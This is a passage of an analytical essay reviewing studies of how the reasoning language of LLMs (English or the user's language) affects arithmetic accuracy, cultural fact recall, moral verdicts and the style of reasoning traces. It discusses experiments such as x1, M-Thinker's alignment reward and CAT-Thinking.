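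A larger problem is that the judge checked whether a trace contained a mistranslation, not whether the mistranslation caused the error. Traces that lead to right answers may contain mistranslations too, and without comparing them with the traces that lead to wrong answers, it is hard to say how much harm mistranslations do.

In *x1*, Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer MGSM questions while reasoning in English and while reasoning in another language. Depending on the language, the model solved 3% to 9% of the problems only when its reasoning was not in English. Mistranslation can explain at most part of this, since two attempts at a problem in the same language also sometimes give different results.

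Saji and colleagues illustrate the error with a Hindi problem about Mike, who had five pen pals but has lost touch with two. The others each send him two five-page letters a week, he sends each of them the same in return, and he takes six minutes to write a page. He therefore writes 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 pages a week, which takes 180 minutes, or 3 hours. The Hindi trace follows these steps. The English trace also has three pen pals remaining, but it has Mike sending only two letters a week in total, which would take one hour. It then adds that he may also write replies, and its answer of 2 hours would fit two letters plus two replies.

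The example is less clear than it looks, because the Hindi version is a translation from English. In English, the pen pals "each send 2 letters a week". The Hindi sentence literally means "They send 2 letters in each week", so "each" describes the week and the reader has to infer that every pen pal sends two. Some of the meaning may have been lost in the translation into Hindi, before the model started reasoning.

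Saji and colleagues argue that the model would have avoided such mistakes by reasoning in the language of the question. That assumes it understands the question well enough. In *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling*, Yong, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the question's language from that of the reasoning language. Their model, s1, is a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on only 1,000 English reasoning examples. They gave the 14-billion-parameter version MGSM questions in 11 languages and made it reason about each language's questions in each of the 11. It scored 94.4% when both the question and the reasoning were in English.

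| Language | Question in this language, English reasoning | Question and reasoning in this language | English question, reasoning in this language |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 90.4% | 89.2% | 94.4% |
| Thai | 89.2% | 86.4% | 94.8% |
| Bengali | 86.8% | 79.2% | 93.2% |
| Telugu | 60.0% | 54.4% | 84.0% |
| Swahili | 59.6% | 44.4% | 84.0% |

Changing only the question from English to Swahili lowered accuracy by 34.8 points, while changing only the reasoning language lowered it by 10.4. The model's main difficulty is understanding Swahili. English is not neutral here, since much of the meaning is lost before the English reasoning starts. But reasoning in Swahili as well didn't help the model understand, and accuracy fell by another 15 points.

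English reasoning seems to lose little of a question's meaning when the model reads the original language well. One reason may be that an English trace can refer back to the original wording. When s1 mixed languages, it mostly did so by quoting the question, as Lin and Jurgens also saw in other models. In a Japanese problem about the fibre needed for a robe, it quoted the phrase for "half of the white fibre", then considered how a slightly different Japanese phrase would have changed the calculation. This suggests that it was still consulting the Japanese text rather than relying only on a translation. Quoting doesn't always prevent mistakes, since the English trace about Mike also quoted part of the Hindi question.

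### Recalling facts

Even if a model interprets a question correctly, it may find the answer harder to recall in English. For instance, a fact about Korean school holidays probably appears more often in Korean text than in English.

Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, tested this with multiple-choice questions from Chinese, Korean and Arabic test sets. They filtered the questions for factual content, kept between 1,060 and 1,466 per language, and translated these into English with Google Translate. The four models, from Mistral, Meta, OpenAI and Google, were ordinary language models rather than reasoning models. Each prompt told the model which language to think in. When that language differed from the question's, some prompts also told the model to answer in the question's language. The table averages accuracy over the four models.

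| Source of questions | Original question, think in original | Original question, think in English | English question, think in English | English question, think in original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63.0% | 62.7% | 57.0% | 58.5% |
| Korean | 68.9% | 68.1% | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| Arabic | 74.0% | 73.4% | 73.7% | 74.6% |

Translating the question into English lowered accuracy by about six points for Chinese and Korean. For Arabic questions, the OpenAI and Google models did better in the original language, while the Mistral and Meta models did better in English. Models therefore do not always recall facts about a place best in its language, at least when they are weaker in that language.

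Telling a model which language to think in had a much smaller but consistent effect. When the question was in its original language, telling the model to think in English lowered accuracy in 10 of 12 comparisons, by 0.6 points on average. When the question was in English, telling it to think in the original language raised accuracy in all 12, by 1.2 points on average.

The effect may be small because of the method. The prompts did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, and the responses were nearly always in the language of the question, so a model told to think in Korean and answer in English may not have written any Korean. The experiment shows that the instruction changed the answers slightly, but not how a full reasoning trace in Korean would have affected them.

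The *x1* models do write full traces. Ye and colleagues built them in two steps from existing reasoning models, including three sizes of Qwen3:

1. The model translated 200 of its own traces into 30 languages and trained on the translations, so that it could reason in any of them on request.
2. For each training question, the model produced one trace in English and one in another language. Ye and colleagues kept the trace whose answer scored higher, dropped ties, and trained the original model on the rest. The result is a model that chooses a reasoning language for each question.

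The cultural training questions came from 45 countries and regions, and a judging model scored how well each answer reflected relevant cultural knowledge. Ye and colleagues tested the models on CulturalBench, which has 1,696 questions about customs in 45 regions. All the questions are in English, so the language of the question can't explain any difference. Accuracy rose from 70.9% to 72.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 78.2% to 81.6% for the 14-billion-parameter model and from 81.3% to 82.0% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

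Ye and colleagues then had GPT-5-mini pick out the cultural facts in each trace that supported the right answer and check whether they were true. The *x1* models' traces contained fewer of these facts than the original models' traces, but a larger share were correct. Multiplying the number of facts per trace by the share that were correct gives a rough count of correct facts, and the remainder are incorrect.

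| Model size | Facts per trace | Share correct | Correct facts (approx.) | Incorrect facts (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 3.37 → 2.66 | 47.7% → 53.4% | 1.61 → 1.42 | 1.76 → 1.24 |
| 14B | 3.35 → 2.77 | 49.1% → 55.3% | 1.65 → 1.53 | 1.71 → 1.24 |
| 32B | 3.56 → 3.00 | 45.8% → 56.7% | 1.63 → 1.70 | 1.93 → 1.30 |

Most of the improvement comes from fewer false statements. The number of correct facts hardly changed, and for the two smaller models it went down. This fits better with the models guessing less, and doesn't fit the idea that a culture's language lets them recall facts they can't recall in English.

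Ye and colleagues credit the reasoning language for the *x1* models' gains, but these models also had extra training on answers that matched known cultural facts. Results with reasoning switched off show how much that training may have helped by itself. Without reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter *x1* model beat its original by 1.7 points on CulturalBench, more than the 0.7 it gained with reasoning on, so the reasoning language may have contributed nothing for this model. The 14-billion-parameter model gained 0.6 points without reasoning and 3.3 with it, which suggests that its reasoning traces mattered.

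They also report that, as models grew, the net benefit of switching language stayed stable on cultural questions but shrank on school arithmetic. They infer from this that English reasoning has a limit that larger models will struggle to overcome. The evidence is thin for such a general claim, because it comes from three sizes of one model family, none above 32 billion parameters.

Two other studies changed the reasoning language without retraining the model and found smaller effects. Tam and colleagues kept the questions of a harder version of CulturalBench in English and again set the reasoning language with an opening phrase, in either English or the main language of the country concerned. They report that the local language helped in two regions, by 1.0 points in southern Europe and 2.9 in Oceania. The Oceania gain cannot be an effect of language, because the local opening for Australia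 and New Zealand was "Okay", the same word that opened the English traces. If two versions of the same condition can differ by 2.9 points, the 1.0-point gain in southern Europe could easily be chance.

Yong and colleagues gave s1 translated exam questions, some of which depend on knowledge of a particular culture, and forced it to reason in the language of each question. The gains were small and inconsistent. On an English-language test of food customs, letting the model reason for longer made it substantially less accurate. Longer reasoning in any language is unlikely to supply cultural facts the model doesn't know, such as what people eat at a Korean wedding.

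### Moral judgement

When a model gives conflicting answers to a factual question in two languages, at least one answer is wrong. Opposite moral verdicts may both be defensible, but a user who gets one doesn't know that she would have got the other in a different language.

Many experiments on how English reasoning affects a model's answers can't isolate the cause of the differences they find. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), which covers six languages, uses the same language for the prompt and the reasoning in each test. If verdicts differ between Hindi and English, the cause may be how the model interpreted the dilemma or how it reasoned about it.

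Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, varied the language of the question and the language of the reasoning separately. They used 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese test set. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. Nine reasoning models judged every dilemma in four conditions, with the question and the reasoning each in English or Chinese.

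Let $Y(q, r)$ be the percentage of dilemmas in which a model finds the narrator at fault, with the question in language $q$ and the reasoning in language $r$. The effect of the reasoning language is the average change when only $r$ changes:

$$\Delta_{\text{reasoning}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(|Y(\mathrm{EN},\mathrm{ZH}) - Y(\mathrm{EN},\mathrm{EN})| + |Y(\mathrm{ZH},\mathrm{ZH}) - Y(\mathrm{ZH},\mathrm{EN})|\Big)$$

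EN is English and ZH is Chinese. The effect of the question language is calculated with the same formula, with the roles exchanged. On the Reddit dilemmas, the reasoning language moved the percentage by 7.2 points on average and the question language by 3.5. On the Chinese dilemmas, the figures were 6.9 and 3.3. The models ranged from under 3 points for Claude Sonnet 4 to over 20 for Baidu's Ernie 4.5.

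For most models, though, changing the reasoning language reversed individual verdicts about as often as changing the question language did. On the Chinese dilemmas, changing the reasoning language reversed clearly fewer verdicts in four of the nine models. This is compatible with the overall percentages if the reversals caused by the reasoning language mostly go one way. Suppose each change reverses 20 verdicts in 100. If 14 become more lenient and 6 harsher, the overall percentage moves by 8 points, but if the split is 12 to 8, it moves by only 4.

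The models usually judged more leniently in Chinese. Li, Kang and De Bie also estimated how much weight each model gave to considerations such as harm, loyalty and fairness. The overall severity changed between conditions, but the order of these weights hardly did, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. This evidence suggests that a Chinese user whose question gets English reasoning would receive a harsher verdict based on much the same priorities.

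Other features of the experiment might account for part of the effect. The instruction told the model to be a native Chinese speaker who thinks only in Chinese, which set a role as well as a language. When the researchers asked for answers in Chinese that applied English moral standards, the effect shrank but did not disappear. Chinese reasoning traces were also about a quarter as long as English ones, and shorter reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts. Some models, mainly Chinese ones, often kept reasoning in Chinese when told to use English. Among the models that followed the instruction well, the reasoning language still had about 1.6 times the effect of the question language on the Chinese dilemmas.

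Reasoning in Chinese does not necessarily reflect Chinese opinion better than reasoning in English. Most models were already more lenient than the human verdicts on the Chinese dilemmas, and they became even more lenient when both the question and the reasoning were in Chinese. Bilingual people also judge some dilemmas differently in a foreign language, so reasoning in either language may be slanted, and there may be no neutral verdict.

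The reasoning language usually mattered less for refusing harmful requests. Tam and colleagues translated 2,000 toxic prompts into seven languages and varied the opening of the reasoning trace. Averaged over four models, the share of prompts that drew a toxic response differed by at most one percentage point between English and native-language reasoning in six of the languages. In Russian, the share was 11.5% with English reasoning and 16.1% with Russian reasoning.

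### The language of the trace or the training behind it

Jinnai found that CAT-Thinking, his version of Swallow trained to reason in Japanese, did poorly on Japanese moral questions, which suggests that reasoning in a culture's language does not improve judgement by itself. He tested it on 3,992 everyday moral scenarios from Japan, a similar English-language set translated into Japanese, and Jubaku, a test of cultural bias.

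| Test | CAT-Thinking | Swallow | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese everyday morality | 86.7% | 88.3% | 70.8% |
| English everyday morality, in Japanese | 72.2% | 75.9% | 72.9% |
| Jubaku | 85.8% | 97.9% | 92.9% |

CAT-Thinking scored below Swallow on all three. Jinnai attributes this to the additional training, which was mostly mathematics, code and logic and may have reduced the model's knowledge of social life. He points out that the model also scored lower on the scenarios from English speakers, so the loss is probably not specific to Japanese culture. The additional training is a plausible explanation, but he did not test it by training a copy with more cultural material.

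Swallow, which had further training on Japanese text, scored 17.5 points higher than Qwen3-8B on the Japanese scenarios but only 3.0 points higher on the translated English ones. It seems to have learned a good deal about Japanese norms from that text, without any reward for reasoning in Japanese.

Only some of these experiments can separate the language of a trace from the training behind it.

| Study | Same trained model throughout | Question language held fixed | Other explanations for a difference |
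|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Kang and De Bie | yes | yes | assigned role, length of trace |
| Tam and colleagues | yes | yes | choice of opening phrase |
| Yong and colleagues | yes | yes | forced reasoning in languages without reasoning training |
| Kang and Kim | yes | yes | no visible trace to check |
| Ye and colleagues | no | yes | training on selected answers |
| Jinnai | no | yes | training mostly on mathematics, code and logic |
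| *One Model, Many Morals* | yes | no | different reading of the question |

When the model and question stay the same, changing the reasoning language has small or inconsistent effects on cultural and factual knowledge. It affects moral verdicts more, although the role and length of the reasoning traces may explain some of this difference. Cultural knowledge improves most when the training also changes.

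As with accuracy, even the cleanest of these designs cannot separate the effect of a language from the effect of the training text in that language. A model may be more lenient in Chinese because of something in the language, or because its Chinese training text contained more lenient judgements. The result is the same for a user, but a developer could fix the second cause by changing the data.

### Returning to the user's language

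A model that reasons in English still has to answer in the user's language. Ye and colleagues measured how often three Qwen3 models gave their final answers to MGSM questions in the language of the question. For nine of the ten languages, the models did so at least 89% of the time. For Swahili, the rates were 26.4%, 49.6% and 64.0%, from the smallest model to the largest. Training the models to choose their reasoning language barely changed these rates, because the training examples came from the models' own output and contained the same fault.

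This shows whether an answer is in the right language, but not whether its meaning has changed. Little meaning can be lost in an MGSM answer, which is just a number, but more can be lost in advice. Hindi has different words for a father's younger brother (*chacha*) and a mother's brother (*mama*), and an English trace about a family quarrel may call either of them "uncle". The model can recover the right word from the question, but none of these studies tested how reliably it does so. Bilingual readers could check for changes in meaning by comparing the conclusion of each English trace with the final answer.

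### When English reasoning improves the answer

A defender of English reasoning can accept most of this and still argue that answer quality matters more than neutrality. If a model knows Swahili poorly, an English trace may distort the question a little and still produce a much better answer. English's advantage in mathematics and science supports this argument, as do some results on broader exam questions. On MMLU questions in Swahili, Tam and colleagues found that QwQ-32B scored 59.8% with English reasoning and 23.8% with Swahili reasoning. The Swahili reasoning score is below chance, so some of those traces probably ended without a usable answer, but such traces don't help the user either.

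Whether reasoning in English or the local language works better depends on the model. On the same questions, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 61.1% with English reasoning and 62.2% with Swahili. Even a model that does better in English overall may do better in the local language on particular questions. The *x1* models used the local language more often for languages in which the original models were weak, such as Bengali, Swahili and Thai. The Qwen3 versions' average accuracy on MGSM rose by 0.5 to 1.1 points, although the extra training may account for some of the gain.

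For a Swahili speaker who wants help with fractions, English reasoning is therefore usually the safer choice at present. If she asks how to settle a dispute over her grandfather's land, the model needs local knowledge and has to judge what is fair. Evidence from arithmetic is of little use in deciding which language would serve her better there.

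## Whether a trace in another language still follows an English style of reasoning

A model that reasons in the user's language may still not reason the way a speaker of that language would. A trace written entirely in Thai can follow a style that the model learned from English examples. That style includes the order of the steps, how the trace expresses doubt and correction, and how much it spells out.

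Suppose a Thai user asks how many matches a knockout tournament with 16 teams needs. Here are two invented Thai traces, in English translation:

> Let me take this step by step. The first round has 8 matches, the second has 4 and the third has 2, so 14. Wait, I forgot the final. 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15.

> Every match knocks out one team. Fifteen teams have to go out, so there are 15 matches.

The trace that adds up the rounds includes a statement of its plan, explicit self-correction and the working for each round. The shorter trace does not explain why fifteen teams must lose. The two also differ in method, which is separate from style. A language-consistency reward gives both traces the same score.

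A Thai student could write either trace, so neither is inherently English or Thai. But the examples and rewards a developer chooses can make one of them far more common, whatever language the model reasons in.

### How a style gets into the training examples

An English style of reasoning enters a trace in another language most directly through translation, because a faithful translation of an English trace keeps its order of steps, false starts and stock phrases. Jinnai limited this effect by ending SFT on translated traces early, and the GRPO stages that followed did not reward an English style.

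His finished model, CAT-Thinking, did move away from the English pattern. On one GPQA biology question that both models got right, Qwen3-8B wrote 11,963 characters. It opened with "Okay, let's try to figure out", went through the options one by one and backtracked openly. CAT-Thinking wrote 1,646 characters of Japanese, mostly as questions to itself, without numbered steps. (The counts exaggerate the difference, because a Japanese character usually carries more than a Latin letter.)

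Jinnai suspects that the traces are short because training limited them to about 4,096 tokens and penalised the model for exceeding the limit, so it would be a mistake to call their brevity a Japanese style of reasoning. The short trace also wrongly suggests that DSG, a chemical that links proteins together, might cut the connections between them.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos avoided translated traces by having commercial models solve each question in Greek. But their structure score reflects a fixed idea of what a good trace looks like, giving 40% of the weight to backtracking and 25% to verification. If each part runs from 0 to 1, a trace that never backtracks can score at most 0.60, and one that neither backtracks nor verifies can score at most 0.35. The short tournament trace does neither, so it could score no higher than 0.35, although nothing is wrong with it.

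Kirouane and Petrocheilos applied the score to a Greek version of a commonsense question set that came with explanations written by people. The explanations averaged 0.27, and none scored above 0.5. New traces for the same questions averaged 0.68, and 97% scored above 0.5. The score mainly separates working through a problem from explaining a finished answer. The gap does not reflect a contrast between Greek and English habits, since the questions and explanations came from an English collection. The score can also detect only the signs of doubt that its designers thought to look for.

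The researchers also tested whether training on more of the preferred style made a model more accurate. One Qwen model trained first on the 15,607 highest-scoring traces, which had an average structure score of 0.836, and another trained first on the same number of randomly chosen traces, which averaged 0.587. The researchers had predicted an advantage of more than two points for the selected traces, but accuracy was 69.5% with the selected traces and 69.0% with the random ones, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. However, both sets came from the same pool, so the experiment compared more of one style with less of it and did not include a very different style.

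The commercial models also passed on their own way of writing Greek. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used the model that had written the mathematics traces to translate some of the arithmetic problems in their test set. The original Qwen model scored 95.6% on problems with human translations and 90.7% on the machine-translated ones. Three versions trained on the Greek traces scored 1.1 to 2.8 points higher on the machine-translated problems than on the human-translated ones. The two sets contain different problems, but all four models were tested on both, so difficulty alone can't explain why only the original model did worse on the machine translations. The researchers conclude that training had adapted the other three to one model family's Greek.

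### A reward for agreeing with an English trace

M-Thinker's training brings English in through the reward itself. Besides the strict language rule, Zhang and colleagues added what they call a cross-lingual thinking alignment reward, which pays a correct answer extra if its trace agrees with an English one. It works like this:

1. Before each round of training, the model attempts the English version of every question eight times. The researchers pick one of the correct attempts at random and keep its trace as the reference.
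2. During training, the model attempts the question in, say, Thai. A judge, the language model DeepSeek-V3, receives the English problem, the English reference and the Thai trace.
3. The judge lists the key results in the English trace: definitions of variables, equations, important calculated values and the final answer. It then looks for a mathematical equivalent of each one in the Thai trace.

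The alignment score is

$$R_{\text{align}} = \frac{\text{key English results that also appear in the Thai trace}}{\text{all key results in the English trace}}$$

A correct answer in the right language and format receives a reward of $1 + R_{\text{align}}$, while a wrong answer receives 0, even if it closely follows the reference.

Zhang and colleagues did not tell the judge to consider order, wording or expressions of doubt. A Thai trace could reach the same results in a different order, never say "wait", and still get the full score. The reward therefore acts mostly on method, though it also affects style in one respect, because the judge counts a result as missing if the trace leaves it implicit.

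For the tournament question, suppose the English reference adds up the rounds, which gives five key results: 8, 4, 2, 1 and 15. Of eight Thai attempts, four add up the rounds, two count the losing teams, and two get the wrong answer. Counting the losers matches only the final 15, so those attempts earn 1 + 1/5 = 1.2. The mean reward is 1.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.82.

| Thai attempts | Reward | Advantage | Advantage without the alignment reward |
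|---|---|---|---|
| Four that add up the rounds | 2.0 | +0.86 | +0.58 |
| Two that count the losing teams | 1.2 | −0.12 | +0.58 |
| Two with a wrong answer | 0 | −1.59 | −1.73 |

Training would make a correct and rather elegant solution less likely, but only if enough of the other attempts did well. If most of them failed, the mean reward would be below 1.2 and training would still reinforce counting the losers.

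The reward relies on the English reference trace being a good example of reasoning. That is plausible for these models, which are more accurate in English, but the trace is checked only for a correct final answer. A trace that reaches the right answer despite a wrong intermediate step could become the standard.

It also assumes that the judge can read Thai well enough to find the matching results. Zhang and colleagues had language experts score 30 traces in each of the five training languages. On average, the experts found 74% of the English results in the other trace, and the judge found 70%. The correlation between their scores ranged from 0.83 for Thai to 0.93 for French, so the judge seems good enough for these languages. They say the reward would be unreliable in a language the judge cannot understand, and suggest not using it there.

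The experts found 63% of the results in the English references in the Thai traces and 85% in the French ones. So the Thai traces did share less with the English references, and the difference was not just due to the judge misreading Thai. The percentage can't show whether the Thai reasoning was worse or used different steps.

The alignment reward seems to help. After one round of training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 35.6% in the five training languages with the reward and 31.7% without it. When the references came from DeepSeek-R1 instead of the model itself, the average was 33.7%. These differences are modest, and smaller than the 7.7-point swing between seeds in the Greek study, which is a reason for caution.

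Even a solid gain would not show that the reference had to be in English. Any detailed, correct solution might work equally well, because the model would get credit for showing its intermediate results as well as for the answer. Using a correct French trace as the reference for Thai questions would test this.

### Counting signs of careful reasoning

Saji and colleagues compared the style of traces more directly. They looked for four behaviours in QwQ-32B's traces on MGSM:

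- setting subgoals, or dividing a task into smaller steps
- verification, or checking a result
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach and trying another
- backward chaining, or working from the desired result back to what it requires

Saji and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to count each behaviour in every trace and averaged the counts over four runs. All four behaviours were more frequent in English traces than in traces in the language of the question. Accuracy was also generally higher with English reasoning.

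One explanation is that the model plans less and checks its work less in languages such as Hindi and Malayalam because it has seen fewer examples of careful reasoning in them. The lower accuracy is consistent with this explanation.

The other explanation is that the count misses careful reasoning that takes a different form. The judge's instructions are to look for explicit signs. Their example of a subgoal is "First I will try to isolate x", and backtracking counts only where the model openly abandons an approach. A trace that corrects a wrong figure without comment might score zero. The short tournament trace would score zero on all four behaviours.

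To check the judge, GPT-4o mini, native speakers counted the behaviours in 30 Hindi and 30 Malayalam traces. They agreed with it in 67% to 87% of cases, depending on the behaviour and language, and Cohen's kappa was between 0.52 and 0.69, which is moderate to fairly good. But the annotators followed the same instructions as the judge. Their agreement shows that the judge applied the definitions reasonably well, but it is little evidence that the definitions suit Hindi. The check also included no English traces, so the judge may be better at finding these behaviours in English.

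Trace length could also explain part of the difference. The counts are per trace, so if the English traces were longer, they had more room for every behaviour. Kirouane and Petrocheilos dropped three of their seven original behaviour measures because the scores mostly followed trace length. On one of these, a Greek-trained model had seemed to get stuck in loops 29 times less often than the original model.

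Three further tests would help separate the explanations:

- **Translate the traces and count again.** If the count for a Hindi trace rises once it is in English, the judge was missing something in Hindi. People would have to check that the translator had not added phrases such as "let me verify".
- **Compare traces of similar length that both reach the right answer.** This would show whether a difference remains once length and success are the same.
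- **Plant an error halfway through a trace and let the model continue.** How often it still reaches the right answer measures checking without relying on any particular phrase. If the model recovers as often in Hindi as in English, the lower count probably reflects how it expresses doubt. If it recovers less often, its checking is weaker.

Zhao and colleagues came close to this last test when they planted errors, but they put them in the final sentence of the trace, where the model had little chance to notice them.

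### What research on essays can contribute

The idea that each language has its own way of developing an argument is old and disputed. In *Cultural Thought Patterns in Inter-Cultural Education* (1966), the applied linguist Robert Kaplan examined about 600 English compositions by foreign students. He drew the typical English paragraph as a straight line, the typical paragraph in what he called "Oriental" writing as a spiral, and that in Romance languages and Russian as a line full of digressions. His article founded the field of contrastive rhetoric.

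In 1987, John Hinds proposed that writers in English are expected to make the connections between ideas clear, while writers in Japanese leave more of them for the reader to work out. If the same applied to reasoning traces, a good Japanese trace might omit steps that an English one would state, and scoring traces by their number of explicit steps would underrate it.

Critics pointed out that Kaplan had studied students writing in a second language, so unfamiliarity with English or the way their schools taught composition could have produced the same patterns. Bernard Mohan and Winnie Lo made this argument about Chinese students in 1985. Ryuko Kubota later objected to treating Japanese writing as a single fixed tradition, because it varies between writers and has changed under Western influence. Kaplan eventually accepted that he had overstated his case.

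Even the parts of contrastive rhetoric that survive this criticism concern essays, which are written for a reader. Working notes mainly help the writer reach an answer. Someone who approaches the point of an essay indirectly may do long division the same way as everyone else. A raw trace is closer to working notes, since training usually rewards the answer and not how easy the trace is to follow. When a company shows the trace to users, it also becomes an explanation, so readers' expectations matter. Contrastive rhetoric is therefore a poor guide to how a model should solve a problem in Thai, but it could suggest questions about how to present the solution.

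It is also unclear where a model would learn a native style of working notes, because people publish finished solutions much more often than false starts, in both Thai and English. Much of the supposedly English style, with its "wait" and "let me check", may instead be the style of recent reasoning models, which happened to develop mostly in English.

### A habit that looks cultural

About 85% of CAT-Thinking's traces open with a version of "Am I permitted to solve this problem?", which in translation could easily be mistaken for Japanese politeness.

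The details suggest an explanation other than deference. The phrase opened every trace on MBPP but was much rarer on HumanEval. Both are sets of Python tasks, so a general habit of deference would hardly produce that difference. All five versions that Jinnai lists begin with a fragment meaning "already done", which makes little sense at the start of the sentence. In several examples the model goes on to answer its own question, saying yes because the problem does not belong to a prohibited category.

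The minimum trace length that Jinnai blames could explain why the model settled on a stock opening, but not why it settled on this one. Its mention of prohibited categories resembles a safety check, so the wording might have come from the training data, some of which GPT-OSS-120B translated or wrote, though this is a guess. Under either explanation, the phrase would be a product of training.

If a Thai model's traces turned out to be unusually concise or tentative, a researcher would need to rule out the token limit, the reward and the source of the examples as possible causes before attributing this to Thai culture. Comparing the traces with notes written by Thai speakers would be a good start.

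### Whether one standard can serve every language

There is a good case for not worrying about where a reasoning style comes from. When a program checks the final answer, a correct Thai trace earns the same reward whether or not it resembles an English one. If backtracking becomes more common in Thai traces under such a reward, the most likely reason is that it helps the model find correct answers, since checking one's work is useful in any language.

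Changing a trace to suit local taste could also remove something the model relies on. Kirouane and Petrocheilos tried a setting that discourages repetition. It lowered the original model's accuracy by 0.4 points and the Greek-trained model's by 9.7. The Greek-trained model apparently depended on repetition that looked like clutter.

As with languages, however, a checker can only reward styles that a model already produces. If all the example traces add up the rounds, the model may never try counting the losers, which also works, and so never be rewarded for it. A checker can also penalise a model for following local conventions. Greek uses a full stop to separate thousands, so 17.500 means seventeen thousand five hundred, but Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that their program read it as 17.5. Of the six answers in this format, the program marked five correct ones wrong. This affected only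 five of 1,100 results.

Very different traces can earn the same reward. On one set of 1,000 Greek questions, the original Qwen model and a Greek-trained version both scored 72.9%, so accuracy gives a developer no reason to prefer either. But the original's median trace was 1,010 words long, while the Greek-trained version's was 150.

The choice of argument still matters to the reader, and which one suits her depends on what she wants to do with the trace as well as on her language. The argument about losing teams may be clearer if she only wants to be sure that the tournament has 15 matches, but she needs the counts of 8, 4, 2 and 1 if she has to book pitches for each round.
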